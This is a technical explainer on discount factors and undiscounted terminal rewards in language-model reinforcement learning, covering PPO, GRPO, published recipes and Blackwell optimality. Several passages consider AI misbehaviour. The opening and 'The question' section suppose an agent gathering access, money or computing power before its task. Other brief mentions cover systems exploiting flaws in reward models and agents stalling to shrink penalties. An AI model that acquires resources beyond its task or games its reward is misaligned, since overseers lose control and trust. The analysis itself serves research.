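# Undiscounted terminal rewards in language-model reinforcement learning

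## The objective and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts and receives a score, or reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, to improve performance in mathematics, programming and tasks that involve software tools. In much of this training, the model receives a single reward at the end of each attempt. The discount factor is a parameter that shrinks delayed rewards when it is below one. Developers tend to set it to one, so that a success counts the same however many steps it took.

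This setting appears to give the learner no reason to finish quickly. It may also mean that slow preparation doesn't reduce the reward, even when a system gathers access, money or computing power before starting its task. How far either inference holds depends on details of the training method, and describing them requires some terminology.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the general aim of the field as finding the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In language-model training, the policy is the model itself, which generates text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define the situation as the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action as the next token. An episode,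 or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or stop. Many models now work as agents, which call tools such as a search engine or a command line and read the results before continuing. A turn is one model message or tool call, usually hundreds of tokens long, and an agent's episode may contain dozens of turns.

A reward is a number attached to a step. A terminal reward is a single score given at the end of the episode, with zero reward at every earlier step. When a mechanical check computes that score, researchers call it a verifiable reward. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave a mathematics answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and ran competition code against test cases.

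The return from step t onward adds up all later rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every further step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁

Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and k runs from 0 to the end of the episode. Suppose the episode has T steps, numbered from 0, and the only reward is a terminal one, R. Every term but the last vanishes, which leaves Gₜ = γ^(T−t−1) R. With γ below 1, the return at the first step shrinks as the episode grows. With γ = 1 the power equals 1 whatever its exponent, and the return is R at every step. A correct proof of 500 tokens and a correct proof of 50,000 tokens both have a return of 1 from their first token to their last. (Setting γ = 1 is mathematically safe here because episodes end, so the sum stays finite.)

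The training objective is the expected return, averaged over prompts and the model's random choices. For a reward of 0 or 1 and γ = 1, this average is the probability of success. Taking longer affects the objective only if it changes the chance of succeeding before the episode stops.

### What counts as a step

The exponent in the return counts steps, so the effect of a given γ depends on what counts as a step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for agents, distinguishes three conventions in current use: each token is an action, each complete response is an action, or the whole interaction is a single action. The table shows the value, at the first step, of a final reward of 1 when γ = 0.99, for a hypothetical episode of ten turns with 500 tokens each and for an episode twice as long.

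| Unit of a step | Steps in the episode | Value at the start | Value if the episode is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 5,000 | about 10⁻²² | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Turn | 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Whole episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A discount that seems mild removes nearly all of the reward when applied per token, but imposes only a modest penalty for slowness when applied per turn. To get the same penalty in a token-level system, a developer would have to set γ to about 0.99998. A per-turn discount also ignores how long the model reasons within a turn, whereas a per-token discount would penalize a long chain of reasoning and a long series of tool calls alike.

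When the whole interaction is treated as one action, there is no later step for γ to discount. Liu and colleagues note that this convention effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. They add that many earlier projects accepted this compromise because it let them use an algorithm built for single answers in multi-turn tasks. A developer can still subtract from the final score of a long attempt, but must deliberately change the reward to do so.

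### From a terminal reward to an update

Training has to use a single score at the end of an episode to update the probabilities of thousands of tokens. It usually does this by computing an advantage, which measures how much better an action or episode did than some comparison value. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. The two dominant algorithms differ mainly in where the comparison value comes from.

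Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value function alongside the policy, usually as a second neural network, to predict the return from any point in an episode. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In the simplest version with a terminal reward and γ = 1, the advantage of a token is R minus the prediction made just before it. If the value function predicted 0.3 and the attempt succeeded, the token's advantage is +0.7; if the attempt failed, it is −0.3. PPO then compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops crediting improvements once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, which keeps each update small. The return is hard to predict for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* observes that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it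 wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final score. PPO for language models also commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, and this penalty can be larger in total for long episodes even at γ = 1.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt as the comparison value. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt receives that advantage. For four attempts with scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58 and the failed attempt gets −1.73. The last column below shows what would happen if a developer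 first discounted each score by γ = 0.9999 per token.

| Attempt | Tokens | Score | Advantage at γ = 1 | Advantage at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 500 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| B, correct | 1,000 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.72 |
| C, correct | 4,000 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| D, wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.66 |

Without the discount, C's successful 4,000-token attempt gets the same advantage as A's 500-token attempt, whereas with the discount C's success would hardly count. The discount matters even more on questions the model has mastered. If all four attempts succeed and γ = 1, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the discount, the four scores would still differ slightly. Dividing by their small standard deviation would scale those differences up to the usual size, and the update would then depend only on the attempts'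 length.

Attempts with equal advantages can still affect training differently if their lengths differ, because of how the objective averages over tokens. The original GRPO formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in C gets an eighth of the weight of a token in A. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement-learning libraries now average over all the tokens in the group instead. Each token then has equal weight, and C as a whole has eight times the weight of A. Neither rule changes the return, but both affect how strongly the model learns from each attempt, which can still affect the length of its outputs.

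### Discounting the objective and discounting the estimate

A γ below 1 in a training configuration can be part of the objective, which means the developer prefers early rewards to late ones. It can also be part of only the estimator, the calculation that estimates how much each action contributed to the total reward. In that case, the developer still wants to maximize the undiscounted sum and uses the discount to make the estimate less noisy.

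*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explicitly uses γ in the second way. Its problem statement contains no discount. The paper introduces γ afterwards because the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of the actions around it, and they become harder to separate as the delay grows. Shrinking distant rewards reduces the noise, but it also means roughly ignoring any effect that arrives much more than 1/(1−γ) steps later, or about 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

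In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) use separate symbols for the discounts in the objective, the policy update and the value function. Theory requires all three to match, but practitioners usually discount the value function and leave the policy update undiscounted. They ran PPO on simulated robot tasks with value-function discounts from 0.95 to 1, scored the results by undiscounted return, and found that the best discount was always below 1. Discounting helped partly by reducing noise and partly, it seems, by giving the network a nearer-term prediction that was easier to learn. A published γ of 0.99 is therefore poor evidence that the researchers who chose it wanted the agent to collect reward quickly.

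A discount in the gradient estimator can produce a policy that favours early rewards even when the intended objective is undiscounted. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) construct a task in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 two steps later. Waiting is better under the undiscounted objective, but with γ = 0.5 in the estimator the later reward is valued at only 0.5, and the usual update always drives the policy toward taking the 1. They also prove that for any γ below 1, this common form of update is in some tasks not the gradient of any objective, discounted or otherwise. At γ = 1, the update matches the true gradient of the undiscounted objective. This makes the language-model case unusually simple, at least in theory, because where γ is 1 throughout, the direction of the expected update agrees with the stated objective.

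The parameter λ (lambda) looks like a discount and appears beside γ in most PPO configurations. It comes from generalized advantage estimation, the method in the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. Write V for the value function's prediction and δₜ for the surprise at step t, meaning the reward just received plus γ times the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The estimated advantage is

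Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the immediate surprise counts. If γ = 1, a step that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.2, whether the payoff is ten steps away or ten thousand. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the sum reduces to R minus the prediction, as in the PPO example above. Between these extremes, a higher λ makes the estimate noisier but less reliant on the value function. A λ below 1 biases the estimate only when the value function is wrong, whereas a γ below 1 biases it even when the value function is perfect.

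In practice the value function is often wrong, and λ can then act on the learning signal much as a discount would. Suppose V predicts the same number everywhere. With a terminal reward and γ = 1, every surprise except the last is zero, and at λ = 0.95 a token 200 steps before the end receives about 0.000035 of the final token's signal. Early steps get almost no credit for a success they may have made possible. DeepSeek-AI compared settings on a mathematics task with a 16-billion-parameter model. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at λ = 1 it came close. The comparison measured accuracy, not whether the lower λ discouraged preparation in particular. It does show that an undiscounted objective can be paired with an estimator that handles long delays badly.

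### The question

The choice of discount matters most for preparation. A setup step earns no reward itself but may raise the chance of success later in the episode, as when a model reads the documentation before writing code. An acquisition step is a setup step that gains something of general use, such as access, computing power, money or information. Setup steps, including acquisition steps, delay the reward, which lowers its value under a discounted objective. Does removing the discount remove the pressure toward quick payoff, and do these steps then carry no penalty?

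The formula for the return determines only what the objective rewards, and only if nothing else in training makes a longer episode score lower than an equally successful shorter one. What training produces also depends on the estimator and on which behaviours the model happens to try. Neither settles the trained model's preferences. Its patience, or readiness to accept delay for a better outcome, is a property of its behaviour, and a model trained with γ = 1 could be patient or impatient when offered a choice between a small gain now and a larger one later.

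## What published training recipes do, and the reasons they give

Developers have trained language models without a discount (γ = 1) since at least 2019, when outputs were a few dozen tokens long. Outputs have since grown to tens of thousands of tokens, but γ has stayed at 1. Most of the reasons that developers and textbook writers now give for this setting did not apply when researchers first adopted it.

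### From 24 tokens to 65,536

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and uses its score as the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used this method to train GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to continue passages in a given style and to summarize articles. People picked the best of four outputs, the reward model learned from their choices, and PPO then trained the language model over two million episodes. The paper lists γ = 1 among its settings but gives no reason for it.

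In the style tasks, the model always wrote 24 tokens, so a discount would have shrunk every final score by the same factor and could not have encouraged the model to finish sooner. The discount would also have been mild, since at γ = 0.99 the first token would still receive 79% of the final reward.

There was a mathematical reason to avoid a discount, although the paper does not mention it. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, and they defined the penalty over the whole output y for a prompt x:

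R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. A training algorithm can subtract each term at its own token, and at γ = 1 the terms add up to the penalty in the formula. A lower γ would penalize a departure from the original model less late in the output than the same departure early on.

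OpenAI kept the setting in its next project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 for models that summarized Reddit posts, with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, extended the method from summaries to general requests, using 31,144 customer prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. The length of a good answer now varied from prompt to prompt, so a discount could have made the model terser. Answers were still short, though, and the examples that contractors wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens.

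Reasoning models write much longer responses than earlier models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for most of its training and 65,536 in the last part. Its training objective, a form of GRPO, has no γ. PPO requires a value for γ, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set both γ and λ to 1 in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, an open project to reproduce R1-Zero's results. They say that conventional reinforcement learning usually treats these values as suboptimal, and they report that a lower γ shortened responses and limited performance.

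Many other teams copied the approach within months. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tabulates the algorithms and rewards of these replications. Most of the rewards score accuracy alone or accuracy and format, though Light-R1 adds a length term. The table has no column for the discount factor, which suggests that the setting receives little attention.

By 2026, nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and researchers rarely explored alternatives, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues. The PPO trainers in verl, TRL and OpenRLHF, three widely used open-source libraries, all default to 1, so a team that builds on one of them gets an undiscounted objective without having to choose it. Hu and colleagues, who based their framework on OpenRLHF, may have adopted γ = 1 this way. Fewer teams therefore considered the choice than the number of recipes with γ = 1 suggests.

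### The reasons

Yang and colleagues give the most common justification for not discounting, which is that episodes end and so the return stays finite. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that tasks that continue forever usually need a γ below 1. Without discounting, an agent that earned 1 at every step would have an infinite return, while at γ = 0.99 its return would be 100.

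Because episodes end, γ = 1 is allowed but not required. Researchers routinely discount in simulated robotics tasks, where episodes also have limited length. With a single terminal reward of at most 1, the return can't exceed 1 however long the episode lasts.

A more substantive reason is that the reward model or checker judges the response as a whole, and people who ask for a proof want a correct proof. Lambert argues that discounting would therefore weaken the credit for early tokens "with no principled justification", and he links this to the use of γ = 1 in virtually all RLHF implementations. This is a good argument against using a discount to assign credit, since the opening lines of a solution often determine whether it succeeds. It is weaker against using a discount to discourage long outputs, which use computing power and keep users waiting. Yang and colleagues suggest that a γ slightly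 below 1 could be a simple way to control length, a use they describe as largely unexplored.

This second reason assumes a single score. Developers also explain why they don't reward individual steps. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including models that grade each step, because it had seen systems exploit flaws in them during large-scale training. Retraining such models also takes substantial computing power. DeepSeek-AI also expected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model being trained could discover. Hu and colleagues similarly say that their reward of 1 or 0 leaves no room for exploitation.

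He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, examine the assumption behind this practice, that only the last token earns a reward. They find it unnatural, because a reader can usually grasp the main point after four-fifths of the words. But they prove that the assumption does little harm if every token has a true but unknown reward and the response's score equals the discounted sum of those rewards. Training can then estimate the correct update without bias from the score alone, whatever the token rewards and γ. This works because rewards earned before a token do not depend on that token, so adding them to the token's return gives the score of the whole response without changing the expected update.

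The theorem implies that a developer who wants each token of delay to shrink the reward by 0.01% can multiply the final score by 0.9999^(T−1), where T is the number of tokens, and run an ordinary undiscounted algorithm on the result. Training with γ set to 1 in the algorithm can therefore still penalize delay, but only if the penalty is built into the score. A plain pass-or-fail check contains no such penalty.

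The length of solutions is now a practical reason not to discount, which it was not in 2019. At γ = 0.99 per token, only about the last 460 tokens of a long solution receive more than 1% of the final reward. Training would mainly improve the closing lines and barely change the reasoning that produced the answer. At R1-Zero's original limit of 32,768 tokens, the first token's share is about 10⁻¹⁴³, which a standard 32-bit number would round to zero. These figures rule out the discount values common in robotics, but not all discounting. At γ = 0.99999, the first token of a 32,768-token attempt would keep 72% of the reward.

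For agents that use tools over many turns, γ = 1 is often a by-product of the choice of algorithm. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point. Doing this at every turn would require sampling several continuations from each turn, then several more from each of those. With four continuations per turn, ten turns would produce about a million branches. Many projects avoid this by treating the whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1 and, as Liu and colleagues point out, also gives up separate rewards for individual turns. Developers who do this have chosen a convenient algorithm and haven't necessarily decided how much time should matter. Some restore some efficiency by adjusting the maximum number of turns.

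Large batches may also make the discount less necessary. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in their 2015 work to reduce noise in the estimated effect of each action, and sampling more attempts also reduces noise. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 in total, for each model update. DeepSeek-AI used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Neither team gives batch size as a reason for its discount setting, but it could help explain why training without a discount works well for language models when it tends to do worse on simulated robots.

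### The recipes compared

The table lists the time-related settings in nine published recipes. For GRPO, whose formula has no γ, the table gives the equivalent value.

| Recipe | Step | γ | λ | Reward | KL term | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Token | 1 | Library default | Reward model, at the end | Yes, in the reward | 24 tokens (style tasks) |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Token | 1 | 0.95 | Reward model, at the end | Yes, coefficient 0.05 | About 48 tokens |
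| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero, 2025 | Whole response | Equivalent to 1 | Not used | Accuracy and format, at the end | Yes, coefficient 0.001 | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage of R1, 2025 | Whole response | Equivalent to 1 | Not used | As above, plus consistent language | Yes, coefficient 0.001 | 32,768 tokens |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage of R1, 2025 | Whole response | Equivalent to 1 | Not used | As above, plus reward models for general prompts | Mostly as in the first stage | Mostly as in the first stage |
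| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Token | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 for the answer, at the end | No | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues, GRPO, 2025 | Whole interaction | Equivalent to 1 | Not used | One total per attempt | None in the formula | Varies by environment |
| Liu and colleagues, turn-level REINFORCE, 2025 | Turn | Adjustable, up to 1 | Not used | Per turn or at the end | None in the formula | Varies by environment |
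| Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) | Turn | Below 1, for correct attempts | Not used | Outcome, decayed by step | Not published | Allows more than 50 turns |

The recipes that allow a discount all treat each turn as a step. Kevin, a model trained to write code for graphics processors over several rounds, and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, both discount across turns. When a step is a token or a whole response, γ is 1 or has no role. This pattern fits Lambert's expectation that discounting may become relevant again as agents mature, because tool calls and web browsing involve distinct decisions with different long-term consequences.

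The KL column also shows a change in practice. Early RLHF recipes relied on the KL penalty, but many recipes for reasoning models now drop it. This removes a term that can grow with the length of an attempt.

### Kimi-Researcher's decaying reward

Kimi-Researcher is a research agent that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in June 2025. It searches the web, browses pages and runs code. At each step it reasons and then either calls a tool or finishes. Moonshot AI trained it mainly with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs no value function and scales the update for each action by the reward credited to that action.

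Training starts from an outcome reward r for the complete attempt. If the attempt is correct and takes T steps, the reward credited to step i becomes

r × γ^(T−i), with 0 < γ < 1

The last step receives the full reward, and each earlier step receives slightly less than the one after it. Moonshot AI says the purpose is efficiency. Two correct attempts may get the same final reward, but the shorter one receives more reward for its first actions.

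The company did not publish γ, so this example uses 0.95. The first action receives a credit of 0.63 in a correct 10-step attempt and 0.38 in a correct 20-step attempt, while the final action receives 1 in both. An opening that led to a 20-step attempt would have to succeed about 1.67 times as often as one that led to a 10-step attempt to have the same expected reward. With γ = 1, any improvement in the chance of success would give the longer attempt's opening the higher expected reward.

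The decay applies only to correct attempts. If failures had a negative reward and the decay applied to them too, the early steps of a long failure would receive a smaller penalty than those of a short one, so the agent could reduce its penalty by stalling.

Moonshot AI's formula also differs slightly from a true discounted objective. If a developer discounted the final reward from the start of the attempt, the exact update would weight every action by the same amount, γ^(T−1). Moonshot AI's formula gives that weight only to the first action and gives larger weights to later ones. Nota and Thomas analysed this common shortcut and proved that in some tasks it doesn't follow the gradient of any objective. The formula still favours early actions that lead to quick success, but it doesn't determine a precise rate at which the trained agent should trade time for accuracy.

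The resulting agent averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through this training. Moonshot AI also built many of the training tasks to require particular tools, which made shortcuts less likely to succeed. In an early experiment, adding a system that discards unneeded documents led the model to use 30% more iterations. An agent trained with a per-turn discount can evidently still do long research when the tasks demand it. But Moonshot AI did not report a comparison run without the discount, so its effect on the number of steps is unknown.

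### What a published γ leaves out

A recipe that sets γ = 1 can still favour short outputs if its reward model learns from labelers who prefer concise ones. Labelers in the 2020 summarization project had instructions to consider whether a summary was "short and to-the-point", and those for InstructGPT had instructions to mark down overly long or rambling answers. The effect may be weak, though, since the summarization models still tended to write close to the maximum allowed length.

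Developers can also adjust the reward to remove a preference for longer or shorter responses. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-AI chose training pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths. It also scored helpfulness only on the final summary shown to the user, so that long reasoning beforehand did not count against a response. These choices affect the incentive to finish quickly but are separate from the value of γ, as are length penalties and hard limits on tokens or turns.

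The published record is also thinnest for the most widely used models. OpenAI stated γ in 2019 and 2020. When it announced ChatGPT, in a passage Lambert quotes, it said only that it had used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The leading closed laboratories now rarely publish such settings, and even Moonshot AI, which explained its decay rule, did not disclose the value it used. The claim that frontier models learn from undiscounted terminal rewards is therefore an inference from open recipes and shared algorithms. This inference is reasonable for mathematics and programming problems answered in a single response, but less secure for agents that work over many turns, since several published recipes for them already discount.

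## Formal analysis of delay: when extra steps cost nothing

Whether setup is worthwhile under a given γ depends on how much it improves the chance of success. Suppose a direct route takes T steps and succeeds with probability p, while a route that begins with k setup steps takes T + k steps and succeeds with probability p′. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the direct route has an expected return of γ^(T−1) p and the longer route has γ^(T+k−1) p′. Dividing both by γ^(T−1) leaves the condition under which setup pays:

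γᵏ p′ > p

At γ = 1, the condition is p′ > p, which doesn't depend on k, so any increase in the chance of success justifies any number of extra steps. When γ is below 1, the minimum ratio p′/p needed to justify setup grows exponentially with k.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agent can start a task at once, finish in 10 turns and succeed 70% of the time. If it first spends 30 turns on setup, such as reading documentation and building a test environment, it finishes in 40 turns in total and succeeds 75% of the time. The table shows the expected return of each route and the success rate the setup route would need to match the direct route's return.

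| γ per turn | Direct route | Setup route | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 70.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.721 | 72.1% |
| 0.9977 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 75.0% |
| 0.995 | 0.669 | 0.617 | 81.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.639 | 0.507 | 94.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.441 | 0.101 | Over 100% |

With a per-turn discount factor of γ = 1, doing the setup first gives a higher expected return than the direct route. The two are equal near γ = 0.9977, and the direct route is clearly better at 0.99. At 500 tokens a turn, the 30 turns of setup take 15,000 tokens, and the break-even γ per token is about 0.999995, so even a per-token γ of 0.99999 would favour the direct route.

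A discount also limits how long useful preparation can be. At γ = 0.99, a setup phase of 36 turns or more can't increase the expected return in this example, even if it makes success certain, because 0.99³⁶ is just under 0.70. Some agent developers use discounts in this range. *IterResearch* (2025), a project on long-running research agents, sets γ to 0.995 per step. The first step of a correct attempt then receives a reward of 0.91 if the attempt takes 20 steps, compared with 0.98 if it takes 5.

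At γ = 1 there is no such limit. If setup raised the success rate only from 70% to 70.1%, it would still be the better route, whether it took 30 turns or 30,000. In a training run of ordinary size, though, the model would probably learn to prefer setup only if the improvement were larger, such as from 70% to 75%. That gap reaches two standard errors after about 640 attempts on each route, while the smaller one takes about 1.7 million.

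Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give another interpretation of the discount, in which an agent that maximizes discounted reward behaves as if rewards kept their full value but each step had probability 1 − γ of ending the episode for reasons outside the agent's control. At γ = 0.99, 30 extra turns carry a 26% risk of interruption. Setting γ to 1 assumes no such risk, so the agent can prepare for any number of steps and still expect to collect the reward.

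### The cost of an idle turn

The extreme case of a slow route is one with a turn that achieves nothing. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much reward an agent loses by taking such a turn. Their training method gives small rewards for progress during an episode as well as a reward for success at the end, so their result covers more than purely terminal rewards.

Take any turn in an episode, and let D be the discounted value, seen from that turn, of all the rewards that arrive after some later point. Now insert an idle turn at that point. Every reward after it arrives one turn later, so D shrinks to γD, while rewards before it stay where they were. The return of the earlier turn therefore falls by

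D − γD = (1 − γ)D

In a correct 10-turn attempt whose only reward is a terminal reward of 1, the first turn has a return of 0.914 at γ = 0.99, and adding one idle turn lowers it by 0.009. Each idle turn reduces the return by 5% at γ = 0.95 and does not change it at γ = 1.

Ma and colleagues call this reduction a "length tax". It depends only on the number of turns, so a turn spent reading essential instructions reduces the reward as much as a blank one. Preparation raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success enough to offset the reduction. In their training runs, a discount factor of 0.95 shortened attempts but also lowered success rates.

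Setting γ = 1 also treats useful and useless turns alike within a single attempt. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two other alarms. In the successful attempt, it first reads the list of alarms and then changes the time. Both turns have a return of 1.5 (1 for the final success and 0.5 for progress still to come), although reading the list changed nothing on the phone. A pointless second reading would also have had a return of 1.5. Only a comparison across many attempts can show that the first reading matters, because attempts that skip it fail more often. Attempts that skip the second reading succeed just as often, so the comparison gives no reason to drop it.

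The progress rewards in this method don't change the result. Ma and colleagues compare an 8-turn success with a 16-turn success in which the agent passes the same three checks, each twice as late. At γ = 1, both attempts have an initial return of 1.5. At γ = 0.95, the initial return is about 1.11 for the short attempt and about 0.79 for the long one.

### The shortest successful route

The worked example suggests that a discount factor close enough to 1 would affect the choice between routes only when they are equally likely to succeed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for tasks with a fixed maximum length and a terminal reward of 1 or 0.

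Write p(π) for the probability that policy π succeeds, and L(π) for the average length of its successful attempts. A success after L steps earns γ^(L−1), and for γ near 1 this is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1). Averaging over attempts gives the expected discounted return:

J(π) = p(π) × [1 − (1 − γ)(L(π) − 1)] + remainder

The remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum number of steps. For the setup route at γ = 0.999, the main term is 0.75 × (1 − 0.001 × 39) = 0.7208, and the exact value is 0.7213. The approximation needs γ to be much closer to 1 when each token counts as a step. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the bound guarantees a remainder below 0.001 only if γ is above about 0.9999986.

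As γ approaches 1, the part that depends on length shrinks towards zero while the success probability stays fixed. Once γ is close enough to 1, a policy with a higher p(π) therefore scores higher, however long it takes. If two policies have exactly the same p(π), their success terms cancel and the shorter one, with the smaller L(π), scores higher.

The theorem uses Blackwell optimality, a concept from the mathematician David Blackwell's 1962 work. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ from some value up to, but not including, 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest achievable success probability and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest successful attempts on average.

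Three policies illustrate the result. Suppose the first two always succeed, by either a three-step or a four-step route, and the first takes the longer route 20% of the time while the second takes it 80% of the time. The third finishes in two steps but succeeds only 90% of the time. At γ = 1 the first two tie. At γ = 0.95 the first scores 0.893, ahead of the second at 0.866 and the third at 0.855. Below about γ = 0.915 the third scores highest. A mild discount therefore favours the faster of the two reliable policies, but a strong one favours a less reliable policy because it saves a step or two.

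*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) introduced the term "Blackwell discount factor" for the threshold between these two regimes. Every policy that is optimal at a γ above this threshold is also Blackwell optimal. If the two routes in the worked example are the only choices, the threshold is their break-even point, 0.9977.

Such a threshold exists whenever there are finitely many policies. For episodes of limited length, the difference in return between two policies is a polynomial in γ. Unless the two returns are equal at every γ, this polynomial has finitely many zeros, and the ranking of the two policies can change only at a zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, there are finitely many such zeros in total, so no ranking changes between some γ below 1 and 1 itself.

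A language model that samples its tokens has infinitely many possible policies, since its probabilities can vary continuously. Ayoub and colleagues get around this by considering a deployed model that always picks its most probable token, which leaves a finite though enormous number of policies. They also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's upper bound on the threshold. This bound is far too loose for choosing γ in practice. For a deterministic task with just ten situations and rewards of 0 or 1, it guarantees only that the threshold is at least about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ below 1, and a computer using standard arithmetic would round a γ that close to 1 to 1. In their experiments, they instead searched for the lowest γ that preserved accuracy in training. These experiments shortened mathematical reasoning with little change in accuracy.

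The threshold is close to 1 when a slower policy succeeds only slightly more often than a faster one. In the earlier example, where 30 setup turns raise success from 70% to 70.1%, the break-even γ is about 0.99995 per turn. Ayoub and colleagues argue that training can shorten responses up to a point without losing accuracy. That holds for a model that writes more than it needs to, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its responses can be made much shorter. If extra reasoning keeps adding small amounts of accuracy, the threshold will be very close to 1, and a discount strong enough to shorten responses noticeably will lose some of those gains.

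Failed attempts don't appear in L(π). A failure earns 0 no matter when it happens, so discounting gives the model no reason to fail quickly. A policy can therefore satisfy the theorem while using its full token budget on every problem it can't solve.

### Discounting as a charge per step

Developers can also discourage length by subtracting a small amount for each step. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small negative reward per step as equivalent to discounting in this setting. The following identity shows why:

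γⁿ = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is a reward of 1 discounted over n steps. The right side is the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 1 − γ for each step, with later penalties discounted. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to predict the remaining length of a response, uses exactly this penalty. When n(1 − γ) is small, the penalties add up to about n(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.999 per turn affects a short successful attempt nearly the same way as a fixed penalty of 0.001 per turn.

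Discounting leaves a failure's score of 0 unchanged, but a flat per-turn penalty makes a long failure score worse than a short one. Suppose an agent can give up now or work for another 30 turns with a 2% chance of success. At γ = 0.999, continuing is worth about 0.019 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent should continue. With a flat penalty of 0.001 per turn, continuing gains 0.02 on average but loses 0.03 in penalties, so the agent should give up. A developer who wants to save computing power may welcome this, but the penalty could also train a model to abandon hard problems that it might have learned to solve.

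Penalizing turns in failed attempts also changes the break-even point. In the worked example, the setup route adds 30 turns and raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, so it breaks even at a flat penalty of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017 per turn. Under discounting, it breaks even when 1 − γ is 0.0023. The break-even flat penalty is smaller because it also applies to the 25% to 30% of attempts that fail.

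Two reward schemes with the same best policy can differ in how easily a learner finds it. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares a reward given only at the goal with a penalty for every step, using the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. A larger gap makes the better action easier to identify from noisy estimates. In one simulated environment at γ = 0.95, the gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. These results concern simpler learners than language models, but they are a reason not to expect a discount and a step penalty to give equal training results just because they have the same best policy.

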